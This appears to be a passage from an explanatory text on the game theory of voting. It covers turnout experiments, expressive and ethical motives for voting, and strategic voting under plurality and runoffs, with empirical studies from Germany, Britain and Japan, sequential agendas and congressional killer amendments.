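Levine and Palfrey explain both deviations with *quantal response equilibrium*, in which people make mistakes, but make a mistake less often the more they lose by it. In their version, a person votes with probability $1/(1+e^{\mu(c-P)})$, where $c$ and $P$ are measured with the value of winning set to 1, and a larger $\mu$ means fewer mistakes. With their estimate of $\mu = 7$, someone whose cost is 0.18 and who has no chance of being pivotal still votes 22 per cent of the time. These mistakes push turnout towards one half, so they raise it most where the equilibrium level is low. They could therefore keep turnout substantial in very large elections, provided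 people are no more careful to avoid a wasted trip to the polls than to avoid losing a few points in a laboratory.

A later experiment found more voting than in equilibrium, even in a small group. Kuo and Wang (2013), in *The Use of Strategy Methods in Experimental Pivotal-Voting Game*, repeated the nine-person elections with 108 students in Taiwan. Before learning her cost, each student stated the highest cost at which she would vote, and a computer then applied that cutoff.

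| Election | Side | Equilibrium turnout | Turnout in Kuo and Wang |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 against 3 | Smaller | 41% | 52% |
| 6 against 3 | Larger | 37% | 42% |
| 5 against 4 | Smaller | 46% | 59% |
| 5 against 4 | Larger | 45% | 52% |

The closeness and underdog effects appeared again, but the smaller side's extra turnout was well above the equilibrium figure. Kuo and Wang suggest that people enjoy an upset, and they estimate that winning from the smaller side was worth about 17 points to their subjects on top of the prize.

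These experiments measured turnout, and their results support the threshold rule as a rough account of who votes. The experiments do not test whether voters choose the ballot they should cast, because participants could not vote for the other side.

Duffy and Tavits (2008), in *Beliefs and Voting Decisions*, asked people how likely they thought they were to be pivotal. In each of seven sessions, twenty students formed two fixed teams of ten and played 20 rounds, making 2,800 decisions in all. A vote, neutrally called a "token", cost 0.18 dollars, and each member of the team with more tokens received a dollar. Before each round, the experimenters announced which team would win a tie, so a pivotal vote was worth the whole dollar and a student should have voted if she put her chance of being pivotal above 0.18. In four of the sessions, students first stated that chance and earned up to ten cents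 for accuracy.

The students put their chance of being pivotal at 0.33 on average, but their decisions were pivotal only 15 per cent of the time. Of those who put their chance at 0.18 or more, only 52 per cent voted, and of those who put it lower, 60 per cent abstained. Allowing for other influences, Duffy and Tavits estimate that the probability of voting rises from 0.15 for someone who sees no chance of being pivotal to 0.34 for someone who is certain of it. Under the threshold rule it would rise from 0 to 1. The students had little to gain from following the rule more closely, because they earned slightly more than they would have by acting exactly on their stated beliefs. In one session, where pivotal decisions were rare, the stated chances had fallen to the true frequency by the last two rounds.

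In a draft covering six sessions and 2,400 decisions, Duffy and Tavits (2006) reported that the team that would win a tie voted more often than the team that would lose one, with estimated probabilities of 0.34 and 0.25. The theory predicts the opposite, with rates of 0.47 and 0.53. Duffy and Tavits note that the design may have caused the higher turnout of the team that would win a tie, since fixed teams could use the announcement to coordinate.

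### Texas liquor referenda

Coate, Conlin and Moro (2008), in *The Performance of the Pivotal-Voter Model in Small-Scale Elections*, tested the model with data from Texas local referenda on liquor sales, where electorates were small enough for one vote to have some chance of deciding the result. They estimated the model's parameters from part of the data and checked its predictions on both that part and the rest. It predicted turnout fairly well, but it predicted closer results than the actual ones.

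The error follows from the model's logic. Suppose 1,000 people vote and each backs the proposal with probability 0.6. The chance of a tie is about one in 30 billion, so nobody with a noticeable cost of voting would have turned out. These 1,000 people would have a reason to vote only if they expected a nearly even split, and the winning margin would then usually be a few percentage points. Coate and colleagues write that elections that people expect to be close "must end up being close". But winning margins in Texas were often large, and a simple model in which people vote to express a view predicted the results better.

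Many people vote even when the result is not in doubt. This is stronger evidence against the pivotal account of turnout than high turnout alone. One can always explain high turnout by assuming low costs, but low costs do not explain why so many people vote in such elections.

### Payoffs from the act of voting

Suppose winning is worth 1,000 to Ann and her vote has a one-in-a-million chance of changing the result. Her expected gain from voting is 0.001, so almost any other feeling she has about voting will outweigh it.

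In 1968 William Riker and Peter Ordeshook added a payoff for doing one's civic duty. Ann votes if $pV + D \ge G$, where $p$ is her chance of being pivotal, $V$ the value of winning, $D$ the satisfaction of voting and $G$ the cost. With $D$ at 5 and $G$ at 4, she votes even if $p$ is zero. $D$ is the same whichever ballot she casts, so it can get her to vote but doesn't affect which option she chooses. She still votes for the option she prefers because of the 0.001.

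An *expressive* payoff comes from supporting a particular option, and it can also change how someone should vote. Suppose Ann wants the street closed but would get pleasure worth 0.01 to her from standing up for the shopkeepers, who want it open. In an electorate of millions, she should vote to keep the street open. On a street of five, where her chance of deciding the result was 0.35, the same pleasure would be too small to change her vote, because her expected gain from voting for closure was 350. Her vote in the large electorate is not sincere by the definition used so far, because she would close the street if she decided alone. But it is a best response, since she now cares about how she votes as well as the result.

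Ethical motives for voting can concern the election's result or the act of voting itself. In *Voting as a Rational Choice*, Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan (2007) conclude that if voters care about the result's effect on everyone else, the expected value of voting is roughly independent of the size of the electorate. Suppose Ann believes that closing would be worth 1,000 to each of a million people, and gives each of them one-hundredth of the weight she gives herself. If her chance of being pivotal is one in a million, her vote is worth about 10 to her. With ten million people, her chance of being pivotal is ten times smaller but ten times as many people benefit, so her vote is still worth about 10.

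This requires the chance of being pivotal to fall only in inverse proportion to the number of voters. *Altruism and Voting* (Evren 2012) shows that it does if people are unsure what share of each side's supporters are altruists. If they know the shares, the chance typically falls exponentially and turnout collapses as before, however altruistic the voters are.

Evren's altruists can be people who value others' welfare or people who get a "warm glow" from acting rightly. The difference can affect whether a vote is sincere. Suppose closing the street is worth 1,000 to Ann personally, but she thinks it would be bad for the town. If she values the town's welfare enough, she would keep the street open if she decided alone, so her vote to keep it open is sincere. If she only gets a warm glow worth 5, she would close the street if she decided alone. In a large election, though, she would vote to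 keep it open, because the warm glow is worth more to her than the expected personal gain of 0.001 she gives up.

In Timothy Feddersen and Alvaro Sandroni's model, ethical voters ask which turnout rule would be best for society if all the ethical people on their side followed it, and they get a payoff from doing their part. Such a rule can shift thousands of votes, so it can be worth following even though a single vote is not worth casting. In *Voter Turnout*, Coate and Conlin (2002) estimated a model of this kind on the Texas referenda and found that it performed better than two alternatives.

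In 1974 John Ferejohn and Morris Fiorina applied the rule of minimising one's largest regret to the decision whether to vote. If Ann stays at home, her worst regret comes when her vote would have mattered, and it is $v/2 - c$. If she votes to close, her worst regret is the wasted cost, $c$. She therefore votes whenever $c$ is below $v/4$. If winning is worth 1,000 to her, she would give up an evening worth 249 to vote, however large the electorate. This explains high turnout and, as with free voting, keeps her vote sincere. But the rule doesn't use probabilities, so turnout should not depend on the size of the electorate or the closeness of the race, and in Levine and Palfrey's experiment it depended on both.

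### Misjudging the chance of being pivotal

Turnout can also be high because people overestimate their chance of being pivotal. In a large field experiment reported in *One in a Million* (Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues, 2017), people substantially overestimated the chance of a narrow margin. Meir and Ghalme, who cite this experiment, ask which kinds of misjudgement could sustain turnout as the electorate grows. They assume that voters estimate their chance of being pivotal from the expected turnout and the expected margin, and vote if the estimate exceeds their cost of voting.

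If people's estimate of their chance of changing the result tends to zero in large electorates even when they expect a tie, only those with no voting cost vote in the end. Large turnouts can last if people believe they have some fixed chance of changing the result when they expect a tie, however large the electorate, but little chance when they expect a clear margin. Turnout then settles near a point where equal numbers on each side are willing to vote.

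Suppose the value of winning is 1, and 60 per cent of people prefer A, with voting costs spread evenly between 0 and 1. The other 40 per cent prefer B. A quarter of them always vote, and the rest have costs spread like those of A's supporters. If everyone with a cost below one-third votes, 20 per cent of the population votes for each side. If slightly more people vote, A moves ahead, the race looks less close, and people's estimates of their chance of being pivotal fall until the extra voters stay at home. Turnout stays near 40 per cent however large the electorate is. There is also an equilibrium in which only B's loyal supporters vote. A's supporters see no chance of winning and stay at home, so B wins even though only a minority of the population prefers it.

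Voters have to overestimate their chance of being pivotal enormously. One of Meir and Ghalme's rules of thumb estimates that chance as 1 divided by the product of the expected margin and the square root of the number of voters. Under this rule, with a million people in this example, about 400,000 vote, A leads by about half a percentage point, and the marginal voter puts her chance of being pivotal at one-third, when the true chance is about seven in a million. Duffy and Tavits's students overestimated theirs by a factor of only about two. The required error is much smaller if most people's voting costs are tiny compared with the value of winning, or if a sense of duty offsets most of the cost.

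People may also treat their own decision as a sign of what others will do. In 1984 George Quattrone and Amos Tversky asked students to imagine supporting one of two parties in an election. They told some that the result would depend on which party's supporters turned out in greater numbers, and others that it would depend on voters who supported neither party. Students in the first group were more inclined to think their party had a better chance of winning if they voted, and they were more willing to vote. Quattrone and Tversky called this the voter's illusion.

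Suppose Ann has 10,000 like-minded fellow citizens, and her own decision to vote makes her expect one percentage point more of them to turn out. She then associates her vote with 100 others, although it causes none of them. In a Bayesian-Nash equilibrium, she would hold everyone else's behaviour fixed when comparing her choices, so those 100 votes would not count as a benefit of voting. The illusion can lead her to vote when her cost exceeds $vP$, but it gives her no reason to vote for the option she likes less. If she imagines like-minded people copying her, voting to keep the street open looks even worse to her.

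## Three or more candidates

Suppose voting is free again, and the council adds a third option to Ann's ballot: closing the street on Sunday afternoons only. She values closing it all day ($a$) at 10, closing it for the afternoon ($b$) at 7 and keeping it open ($c$) at 0. Under *plurality rule*, each resident votes for one option and the option with the most votes wins, with ties settled by a random draw. Ann's preferences are still private, but voting for all-day closing is no longer always her best response.

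The other two options can now compete for first place while her favourite trails. The table gives her expected payoff from each ballot when two options tie among the other votes and the third is at least two votes behind.

| Tie among the other votes | Ann votes for $a$ | Ann votes for $b$ | Ann votes for $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ and $b$ | 10 | 7 | 8.5 |
| $a$ and $c$ | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| $b$ and $c$ | 3.5 | 7 | 0 |

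In the last row, a vote for $a$ leaves the choice between $b$ and $c$ to chance, while a vote for $b$ elects $b$. Neither vote dominates the other. Osborne proves that with four or more voters, weak dominance rules out only abstaining and voting for one's least-favoured option.

### One probability for each pair

Ann therefore has to judge which tie is most likely. Myerson and Weber (1993), in *A Theory of Voting Equilibria*, describe voters who act on their preferences and on their perceptions of which pairs of candidates might be in contention. Let $p_{ij}$ be the amount by which one more vote for $i$ raises $i$'s chance of winning at the expense of $j$. In a large electorate, this is roughly the probability that $i$ and $j$ tie for first place, and it is about the same for an extra vote in the other direction. If $u_i$ is the value Ann puts on $i$ winning, her expected gain from voting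 for $i$ instead of abstaining is

$$G_i = \sum_{j \neq i} p_{ij}\,(u_i - u_j)$$

Suppose Ann puts the probabilities at 0.001 for $a$ and $b$, 0.002 for $a$ and $c$, and 0.01 for $b$ and $c$. The next table shows her gains with these probabilities, and then with the last two swapped.

| Ballot | $b$–$c$ tie most likely | $a$–$c$ tie most likely |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0.001 × 3 + 0.002 × 10 = 0.023 | 0.001 × 3 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.103 |
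| $b$ | −0.001 × 3 + 0.01 × 7 = 0.067 | −0.001 × 3 + 0.002 × 7 = 0.011 |
| $c$ | −0.002 × 10 − 0.01 × 7 = −0.090 | −0.01 × 10 − 0.002 × 7 = −0.114 |

With the first set of beliefs she should vote for $b$, and with the second for $a$. She reasons strategically both times, but only the first ballot is insincere. Unlike in a two-option election, her best vote depends on the ratios between the tie probabilities. With the other two probabilities at their first values, $b$ is the better vote if the chance of a $b$–$c$ tie exceeds about 0.0037.

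The strength of Ann's preferences matters too. If she valued $b$ at 1 instead of 7, then under the first set of beliefs a vote for $a$ would be worth 0.029 and a vote for $b$ would be worth 0.001. Two people with the same ranking and the same beliefs can therefore have different best ballots, which could not happen with two options.

### The divided majority

Suppose 100 residents vote. Twenty-five share Ann's ranking, and 30 prefer $b$ to $a$ and $a$ to $c$. The other 45 want the street open and dislike both kinds of closing equally. Theorists call this a *divided majority*. If everyone votes sincerely, $c$ wins with 45 votes to 30 for $b$ and 25 for $a$, although 55 residents rank $c$ last.

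No resident can change that result alone, so it is a Nash equilibrium. It is also an equilibrium for all 55 to vote for $a$, or for all 55 to vote for $b$. Nobody votes for her least-favoured option in any of these equilibria, so weak dominance rules out none of them, although it did rule out the unanimous vote for an outcome nobody wanted. Removing dominated ballots repeatedly would help if more than two-thirds of the residents ranked $c$ last. Everyone could then work out that $c$ would get less than a third of the votes and lose, and would choose between $a$ and $b$ as in a two-option election. In this example only 55 per cent rank $c$ last.

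Voters' beliefs about the race can be self-fulfilling in such an election. If the 55 believe from a poll that the contest is between $b$ and $c$, Ann and the others who share her ranking vote for $b$, which wins 55–45. No one votes for $a$, which seems to confirm that it had no chance. If the poll had instead led them to believe that the contest was between $a$ and $c$, $a$ would have won 55–45 and that belief would have seemed just as sound. In Myerson and Weber's *voting equilibrium*, voters act on their perceptions of the race and so produce a result that justifies those perceptions.

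Thomas Palfrey showed in 1989 that sincere voting becomes hard to sustain in a large divided majority. In Osborne's version, each voter independently prefers $a$, $b$ or $c$ with probabilities 0.25, 0.30 and 0.45. If everyone votes sincerely, each additional voter multiplies the chance of a tie between $b$ and $c$ by about $1 - (\sqrt{0.45} - \sqrt{0.30})^2$, or 0.985. The factor for $a$ and $c$ is 0.971, because $a$ is further behind. Every extra hundred voters therefore roughly quadruples the chance of a $b$–$c$ tie relative to an $a$–$c$ tie. Osborne calculates that with more than 320 voters, ties and near-ties between $b$ and $c$ account for over 99 per cent of a voter's chance of being pivotal. Even someone who values $b$ at a twentieth of what she values $a$ should then vote for $b$.

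In a large enough electorate of this kind, if people with the same preferences vote alike and avoid dominated ballots, only two options get any votes. This is an extreme form of *Duverger's law*, Maurice Duverger's observation that plurality rule tends to produce two main parties.

The result depends on voters knowing almost exactly how large each group is and agreeing about it, which Osborne finds implausible. If the shares are uncertain, a tie between $a$ and $c$ may remain fairly likely in an electorate of any size, and supporters of $a$ may do best to vote for it. Disagreement can also sustain sincere voting, because both groups in the majority can vote for their own favourites if each thinks it is the larger. If each thinks it is the smaller, there can be an equilibrium in which $a$'s supporters all vote for $b$ and $b$'s supporters all vote for $a$.

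In *Theory of Strategic Voting*, Myatt (2007) gives each voter a private signal of how much support the candidates have. The model then has a single equilibrium. When two candidates split the majority's support, some supporters of the weaker one switch to the stronger and others do not. He cites New York's 1970 Senate election, which the conservative James Buckley won with 38.82 per cent of the vote while two more liberal opponents shared the remaining 61.18 per cent.

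### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

No reasonable voting rule without an element of chance can always spare Ann these calculations. Gibbard (1973) proved this in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Mark Satterthwaite published the same result in 1975. Their theorem covers rules that choose one of three or more options for every possible set of voters' rankings. If such a rule always chooses an option that everybody ranks first, and nobody can ever gain by misreporting her ranking, then the rule is a dictatorship, meaning that one voter's favourite always wins.

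Osborne explains why letting people misreport and building a correction into the rule does not avoid the theorem. Suppose each voter had a ballot that was best for her whatever the others did. The organisers could then ask for true rankings and fill in those ballots on the voters' behalf. Nobody would gain by lying to the organisers, so the theorem would apply to the whole arrangement.

The theorem has limited consequences for majority rule. It does not cover votes between two options. With three or more options, there are several ways to extend majority rule, and under each of them some voter can gain by misreporting in some situation. The theorem does not show how often such situations arise, how much the voter would gain, or whether she could recognise one. Sincere voting can still be a best response to particular beliefs, as it was for Ann when the $a$–$c$ tie was most likely.

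Rules that use chance can make sincere voting always a best response without giving any voter dictatorial power. In 1978 Gibbard showed that all such rules combine two devices, which *Fully sincere voting* (Wolitzky 2009) describes as a weighted random dictatorship and a restriction of the outcome to two fixed options. For example, the council could draw two of the three options by lot and hold a majority vote between them. Sincere voting would then be a best response for every resident, but the draw might exclude the option that everyone liked best.

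Under *approval voting*, people may vote for as many options as they like, so Ann never has to abandon her favourite, $a$. Her best vote still depends on her beliefs about which ties are likely. With either set of beliefs in the earlier table, she does best to approve both $a$ and $b$, but if a tie between $a$ and $b$ were more than seven-thirds as likely as a tie between $b$ and $c$, she should leave $b$ off.

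### Choosing the median

The theorem applies to rules that must work for every possible ranking. Honest voting is easier to achieve when the options lie along a line and preferences are *single-peaked*, meaning that each person has a favourite point and likes options less the further they are from it on either side.

Suppose Ann and her four neighbours are deciding how many hours to close the street, and each names a number. The others name 0, 3, 6 and 8, and Ann's favourite is 2. If the middle number (the median) wins, the street closes for 3 hours. Naming 0 instead would leave the median at 3, and naming 8 would raise it to 6. By naming another number, she can move the result away from 2 but never towards it, so naming her true favourite is weakly dominant. If the average won instead, the result would be 3.8 hours, and she could lower it to 3.4 by naming 0.

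When the number of voters is odd, the median favourite is also the *Condorcet winner*, the option that beats every other in a two-way majority vote. Osborne shows that if the permitted preferences guarantee that a Condorcet winner exists, a rule that selects it gives nobody a reason to lie. If Ann prefers $b$ to the winner, her truthful ballot already counts for $b$ in the comparison between them, so exaggerating her preference for $b$ cannot help it.

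Single-peaked preferences do not guarantee that honest voting is a best response under plurality rule. Ann's values of 10, 7 and 0 are single-peaked when the options run from all-day closing to none, but she still did better by voting for $b$ instead of $a$ when a $b$–$c$ tie was most likely. To make honest voting a best response, the council must also choose a median rule and restrict people to naming one point. It also needs some reason to think that preferences are single-peaked, which is more plausible for hours or spending than for a field of candidates.

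### Majority runoffs

Under a majority runoff, the two leading options go to a second round if none wins more than half the votes in the first. Sincere voting is weakly dominant in the second round because only two options remain. For the 100 residents with a divided majority, sincere voting sends $c$ and $b$ to the second round, where $b$ wins 55–45, so nobody has to desert $a$ to stop $c$.

In the first round, though, a vote can also decide who qualifies. Suppose instead that 40 residents favour $c$, 35 favour $a$ and 25 favour $b$, and that 15 of $b$'s supporters prefer $c$ to $a$. If everyone votes sincerely, $c$ and $a$ qualify and $c$ wins 55–45. If $b$ had qualified instead of $a$, $b$ would have won 60–40 with the votes of $a$'s supporters. If Ann's vote decides whether $a$ or $b$ qualifies, she has to compare 10 times $a$'s chance of beating $c$ with 7 times $b$'s chance. If those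 chances are 0.2 and 0.8, the products are 2 and 5.6, so she should vote for $b$.

Runoffs seem to reduce desertion. *On the Extent of Strategic Voting* (Spenkuch 2013) reports that Thomas Fujiwara studied Brazilian mayoral elections, some held with runoffs and some under simple plurality, and found that third-placed candidates were more likely to lose supporters under simple plurality.

In French parliamentary and local elections, a third candidate can sometimes enter the second round. Pons and Tricaud (2017) use this feature in *Expressive Voting and Its Cost* to compare runoffs with two and three candidates. A second round with three candidates is a plurality election, so sincere voting is no longer dominant. According to a research summary from the French institute IPP, third-placed candidates who qualify generally stay in the race, and many of their supporters vote for them rather than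 the top-two candidate they prefer. This mostly hurts the candidate closest to them ideologically, and often causes that candidate's defeat.

### Where beliefs come from

*Polls and past results.* Under plurality rule, knowing the current scores is enough to tell whether an insincere vote would benefit the voter, as *An Enriched Model of Strategic Voting under Uncertainty* (2026) points out. But polls cover only some voters, some of whom may be undecided. Polls and past results can still be very useful to a voter, because she needs to know only which candidates are in contention. Eggers and Vivyan (2019), in *Who votes more strategically?*, found that forecasts for British constituencies based on polls and earlier results were rarely wrong about which parties were competitive, even when they predicted the wrong winner.

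*Small samples.* A voter who sees no polls may still know how a few friends intend to vote. Osborne and Rubinstein (2003), in *Sampling equilibrium, with an application to strategic voting*, assume that each voter asks two randomly chosen people and treats their answers as exactly representative of the electorate. She abandons her favourite only if each of the other two candidates has the support of one of them. In a *sampling equilibrium*, the resulting votes match the intentions people reported.

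Under this procedure, a supporter of $a$ in the divided majority of 100 residents meets one intending voter for $b$ and one for $c$ with probability 2 × 0.30 × 0.45 = 0.27, so 27 per cent of $a$'s supporters switch to $b$. A supporter of $b$ switches to $a$ with probability 2 × 0.25 × 0.45 = 0.225. About 6.75 per cent of the electorate therefore switches in each direction. More than an eighth of voters do not vote for their favourite, but the totals remain 25, 30 and 45, and $c$ still wins.

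Strategic votes do not cancel out when they all go to the same candidate. Osborne and Rubinstein study a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing candidate, where left-wing and right-wing voters both rank the centrist second. If 40 per cent of voters are on the left, 40 per cent on the right and 20 per cent in the centre, their equations imply that the centrist wins with about 39 per cent of the vote. When the two wings are equal in size, the centrist needs the support of more than a seventh of the electorate to win outright. If the centrist's own supporters may also desert, the threshold rises to a fifth. A centrist with no supporters gets no votes, because no voter's sample includes anyone who intends to vote for the centrist.

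Voters in this model overreact to two answers. The model also leaves out people's tendency to have friends who agree with them, and someone who mostly meets supporters of her own candidate would rarely see a reason to switch.

### How many voters desert their favourite

In a laboratory, experimenters assign the payoffs, so they know which participants vote for a candidate other than their favourite. In the 1990s, Robert Forsythe and colleagues ran three-candidate elections in which the majority was split between two candidates. The minority's candidate won less often when the participants held a poll first. In real elections, researchers see ballots but not preferences, and studies of three countries have dealt with this in different ways.

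In German parliamentary elections, each voter casts two votes. A party's share of the *list vote* largely determines its share of seats, as long as it gets at least 5 per cent, so almost everyone has reason to cast that vote sincerely. The *candidate vote* elects a local member by plurality. Spenkuch compares the two votes across precincts in the 2005 and 2009 elections. Suppose a party's list share is ten percentage points higher in one precinct than in another in the same district. If everybody voted sincerely, its candidate's share would also be about ten points higher. For candidates with no chance of winning, the estimated difference is only about 6.5 points, so about 35 per cent of their supporters desert them.

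The comparison is between precincts for the same candidate, so it accounts for the candidate's personal appeal. Voters also desert more often when they have more reason to, as when a contender belongs to a potential coalition partner or when people see the election as critical. Spenkuch estimates that about one district in ten would have elected someone else if everyone had voted sincerely, although the changes partly offset each other in parliament.

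Eggers and Vivyan used surveys of 24,923 British voters at the general elections of 2005, 2010 and 2015. They took each respondent's ratings of the parties, from 0 to 10, as her payoffs, and estimated the probability of every tie for first place in her constituency. They then calculated the expected payoff of her best insincere vote minus that of a sincere vote. Ann's figure with her first set of beliefs would be 0.067 − 0.023 = 0.044. The survey figures are much smaller. In Oxford West and Abingdon in 2010, the chance of a tie between the Conservatives and the Liberal Democrats was about 8 in 100,000. A Green supporter who rated the Liberal Democrats at 10 and the Conservatives at 0 would have gained about 0.0008 by voting Liberal Democrat, which is close to the largest incentive in the sample.

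In Colne Valley in the same year, three parties were competitive, and a party's place in the race did not by itself determine its supporters' best vote. Labour came third, but a Labour supporter should have switched to the Liberal Democrats only if they liked them almost as much as Labour. One who disliked the Liberal Democrats almost as much as the Conservatives should have stayed with Labour.

About a third of the respondents stood to gain from an insincere vote, and 38.7 per cent of them cast the best one available, compared with 3.5 per cent of everyone else. The rate rose with the size of the incentive, to around half in the top tenth. Among those who stood to gain, 41 per cent of voters aged 60 or over cast the best insincere vote, compared with 32 per cent of those under 30.

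Kawai and Watanabe (2013), in *Inferring Strategic Voting*, estimated a model of voting from Japanese general-election data. They found that between 63.4 and 84.9 per cent of voters were strategic, but only 1.4 to 4.2 per cent of these voted for someone other than their favourite. The rest also considered which candidates might win, and concluded that their favourite was the best choice.

### Why the estimates differ

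The percentages refer to different groups of people.

| Study | Group | Share voting for someone other than their favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Kawai and Watanabe, Japan | Strategic voters | 1.4–4.2% |
| Spenkuch, Germany | Voters whose favourite has no chance | About 35% |
| Eggers and Vivyan, Britain | Voters who would gain from an insincere vote | 38.7% (best insincere vote only) |
| Eggers and Vivyan, Britain | All voters in the sample | About 15% (best insincere vote only) |

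The German and British figures for people with a reason to desert are close, although one comes from vote counts and the other from surveys. In Japan, the corresponding share of all voters is below 4 per cent, compared with 15 per cent in Britain. Part of that gap could be real, since voters whose favourite is a contender usually have no reason to desert. But Kawai and Watanabe had to estimate preferences and strategic behaviour from the same data, so their figures depend more on their model than the German and British figures do.

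Survey estimates of strategic voting can differ by a factor of seven depending on the survey's design, according to a finding by Michael Alvarez and Jonathan Nagler that Spenkuch cites. Asking people whether they voted tactically also gives lower figures. In Britain, some respondents who cast the best insincere vote gave no explanation for it, and others said they had voted for the best party.

In Britain, people deserted their preferred option more often as the incentive grew, so how strategic a group appears depends partly on the choices it faces. The figure of 35 or 39 per cent therefore does not mean that this share of the population is strategic and the rest sincere. Using the German system again, Spenkuch (2018) found in *Expressive vs. strategic voters* that neither the pivotal-voter model nor a model of purely expressive voting could explain the main patterns, and that voters did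 not divide neatly into the two types. In *From strategic voters to strategic options*, Fieldhouse and Fisher (2026) likewise propose reframing strategic voting in multiparty plurality elections around the options voters have.

These findings show that many people vote as if they had compared the probabilities of the ties, but not that they did. Eggers and Vivyan deliberately leave open how people decide, and suggest that a rule of thumb such as "vote for your favourite viable party" might predict votes better than their own measure. In most constituencies this rule would lead to the same vote as comparing the probabilities. It fails in three-way races such as Colne Valley, where a voter can do best by voting for another candidate even though their favourite still has a chance.

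## A two-option vote that affects later decisions

Suppose the council settles the future of Ann's street in two votes. The first is between closing it all day on Sundays ($x$) and closing it only on Sunday afternoons ($y$). The second is between the winner and keeping the street open ($z$). Each ballot has two options, voting is free and all the residents know what they want. But the proof that sincere voting is weakly dominant assumed that only the winner of the vote matters, and here the first vote also decides which option faces $z$ in the second.

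Three residents vote. Ann values $x$ at 10, $y$ at 7 and $z$ at 0.

| Resident | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | $x$ | $y$ | $z$ |
| Bea | $y$ | $z$ | $x$ |
| Carl | $z$ | $x$ | $y$ |

If everyone votes sincerely, Ann and Carl elect $x$ over $y$, and then Bea and Carl elect $z$ over $x$. The street stays open and Ann gets 0. If Ann instead votes for $y$ in the first round, she and Bea elect $y$ over $x$ and then over $z$, and Ann gets 7.

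Ann is pivotal in the first vote because Bea and Carl disagree. The ballot offers $x$ and $y$, but electing $x$ leads to $z$, so her real choice is between $z$ and $y$. In her payoff table, the gain from electing $x$ over $y$ is therefore −7, although she prefers $x$ to $y$.

### Working back from the last vote

Nothing follows the last vote, so sincere voting is weakly dominant there. Anyone who knows the residents' rankings can therefore predict that $z$ would beat $x$ and that $y$ would beat $z$. This makes the first vote an ordinary choice between $z$ and $y$, since choosing $x$ leads to $z$ and choosing $y$ leads to $y$. Ann and Bea prefer $y$ and vote for it, while Carl votes for $x$ because it leads to $z$.

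This method is called *backward induction*, and it works for any number of rounds. Farquharson, who finished *Theory of Voting* in 1958, called the resulting behaviour sophisticated voting. Osborne defines it as a set of strategies that form an equilibrium at every stage, and in which nobody uses a weakly dominated strategy in the rest of the game. Excluding weakly dominated strategies rules out unanimous votes for options that most people oppose, as it did in a single two-option vote.

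A majority prefers $x$ to $y$, a majority prefers $y$ to $z$, and a majority prefers $z$ to $x$, so there is no Condorcet winner. The result then depends on the order of the votes.

| First vote | Winner then meets | Winner if all vote sincerely | Winner under sophisticated voting | Who votes insincerely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ against $y$ | $z$ | $z$ | $y$ | Ann |
| $x$ against $z$ | $y$ | $y$ | $x$ | Carl |
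| $y$ against $z$ | $x$ | $x$ | $z$ | Bea |

Sincere voters elect whichever option enters last, and sophisticated voters elect the option that beats it. The person who sets the order can therefore choose the outcome, but only if she knows how the residents will vote.

When there is a Condorcet winner, sophisticated voters elect it under any sequence of two-way votes, but they may have to vote insincerely. Suppose Carl now ranks the options $z$, $y$, $x$, which makes $y$ the Condorcet winner. The council first asks the residents whether to adopt $y$ at once, and if they reject it, they choose between $x$ and $z$. If Ann votes no in the hope of getting $x$, Carl also votes no in the hope of getting $z$, and then he and Bea elect $z$. Ann should have voted for $y$ in the first vote, even though she prefers $x$.

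She would not have this problem if the first question were whether to close the street at all, with the choice between $x$ and $y$ to follow. Osborne presents a result by Andreas Kleiner and Benny Moldovanu that covers such cases. If preferences are single-peaked and each ballot divides the remaining options into two blocks at some point along the line, it is an equilibrium for each person to vote for the block that contains her favourite remaining option.

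The proof relies on what Ann can infer if her vote is pivotal. Her vote to close the street decides the first ballot only if the others split evenly, so half of them want it open. Those people will support the shorter closure in the second ballot, and with Ann's vote they can elect it. By voting to close, she is therefore sure of getting at least $y$, which she prefers to $z$. All she needs to know about the others' rankings is that they are single-peaked.

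### Killer amendments

In the United States Congress, members usually vote on an amendment before they vote on the bill itself. Opponents of a bill can try to exploit this order. Suppose one majority prefers the bill to the status quo, another prefers the amended bill to the original, and a third prefers the status quo to the amended bill. If everyone votes sincerely, the amendment passes and the bill then fails. Supporters of the bill who also like the amendment are in Ann's position, and they can save the bill by voting against the amendment.

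Finocchiaro and Jenkins's *In Search of Killer Amendments in the Modern Congress* lists five historical killer amendments that earlier scholars had identified, all concerning race. In each case, the accepted explanation is that some of the bill's supporters voted for the amendment because they doubted they could explain a vote against it to their constituents. Those members' payoffs depended on how they voted as well as on the outcome, so a sincere vote could be a best response even though it killed the bill.

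The most disputed case is the Powell Amendment of 1956, which would have denied federal money for building schools to segregated districts. William Riker argued that enough southern Democrats supported the school bill for it to pass without the amendment. Several later scholars doubted this, and the House never voted on the bill in its original form. In 2003, however, Evans and colleagues published records in which party officials counted many southern Democrats as in favour or leaning that way. By their reckoning, the original bill would have passed easily.

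Finocchiaro and Jenkins then searched the House's recorded votes from 1953 to 2004 for bills that failed after members had amended them. They found five likely killer amendments, including four that earlier studies had not identified. Wilkerson (1999), in *“Killer” Amendments in Congress*, examined 76 alleged killer amendments from the 103rd and 104th Congresses and could not attribute any bill's defeat to one of them. He also found that identifiable strategic voting was extremely rare.

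If majorities often formed cycles, we would expect many successful killer amendments or many strategic votes against them. Both are rare, which suggests that such cycles seldom reach the floor, perhaps because party leaders block the amendments that would create them. But these studies may also miss some strategic voting, because they estimate members' preferences from their other votes with a method that assumes those votes were sincere.

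### Losing the first vote to gain weight in the second

A vote can also change how much say a person has in the next decision. Biard, Diss and Larabi (2026), in *A weighted mechanism for minority voting in sequential voting*, study a committee that votes on two unrelated projects. Everyone has a full vote on the first. On the second, those who voted with the winning side have a reduced weight between 0 and 1, while the losers keep a full vote. The aim is to make it less likely that the same people lose twice.

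In the five-member example, the reduced weight is 0.6, and four members, including Ann, gain from the first project. If all four vote sincerely, the project passes 4–1 and Ann's weight falls to 0.6. If she alone of the four votes against it, the project still passes, 3–2, and she keeps a full vote. If the others are equally likely to support or oppose the second project, voting against the first raises her chance of being on the winning side in the second vote from 0.69 to 0.75. But if two of the four try this, the first project fails.

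Biard and colleagues find an equilibrium in which just enough members of the majority vote sincerely to pass the project, while the rest vote against it. In the example, three of the four majority members vote sincerely, and any of the four could be the one who does not. The member who dislikes the project votes sincerely because joining the winning side would reduce her voting weight. Everyone votes sincerely on the second project because no vote follows it.

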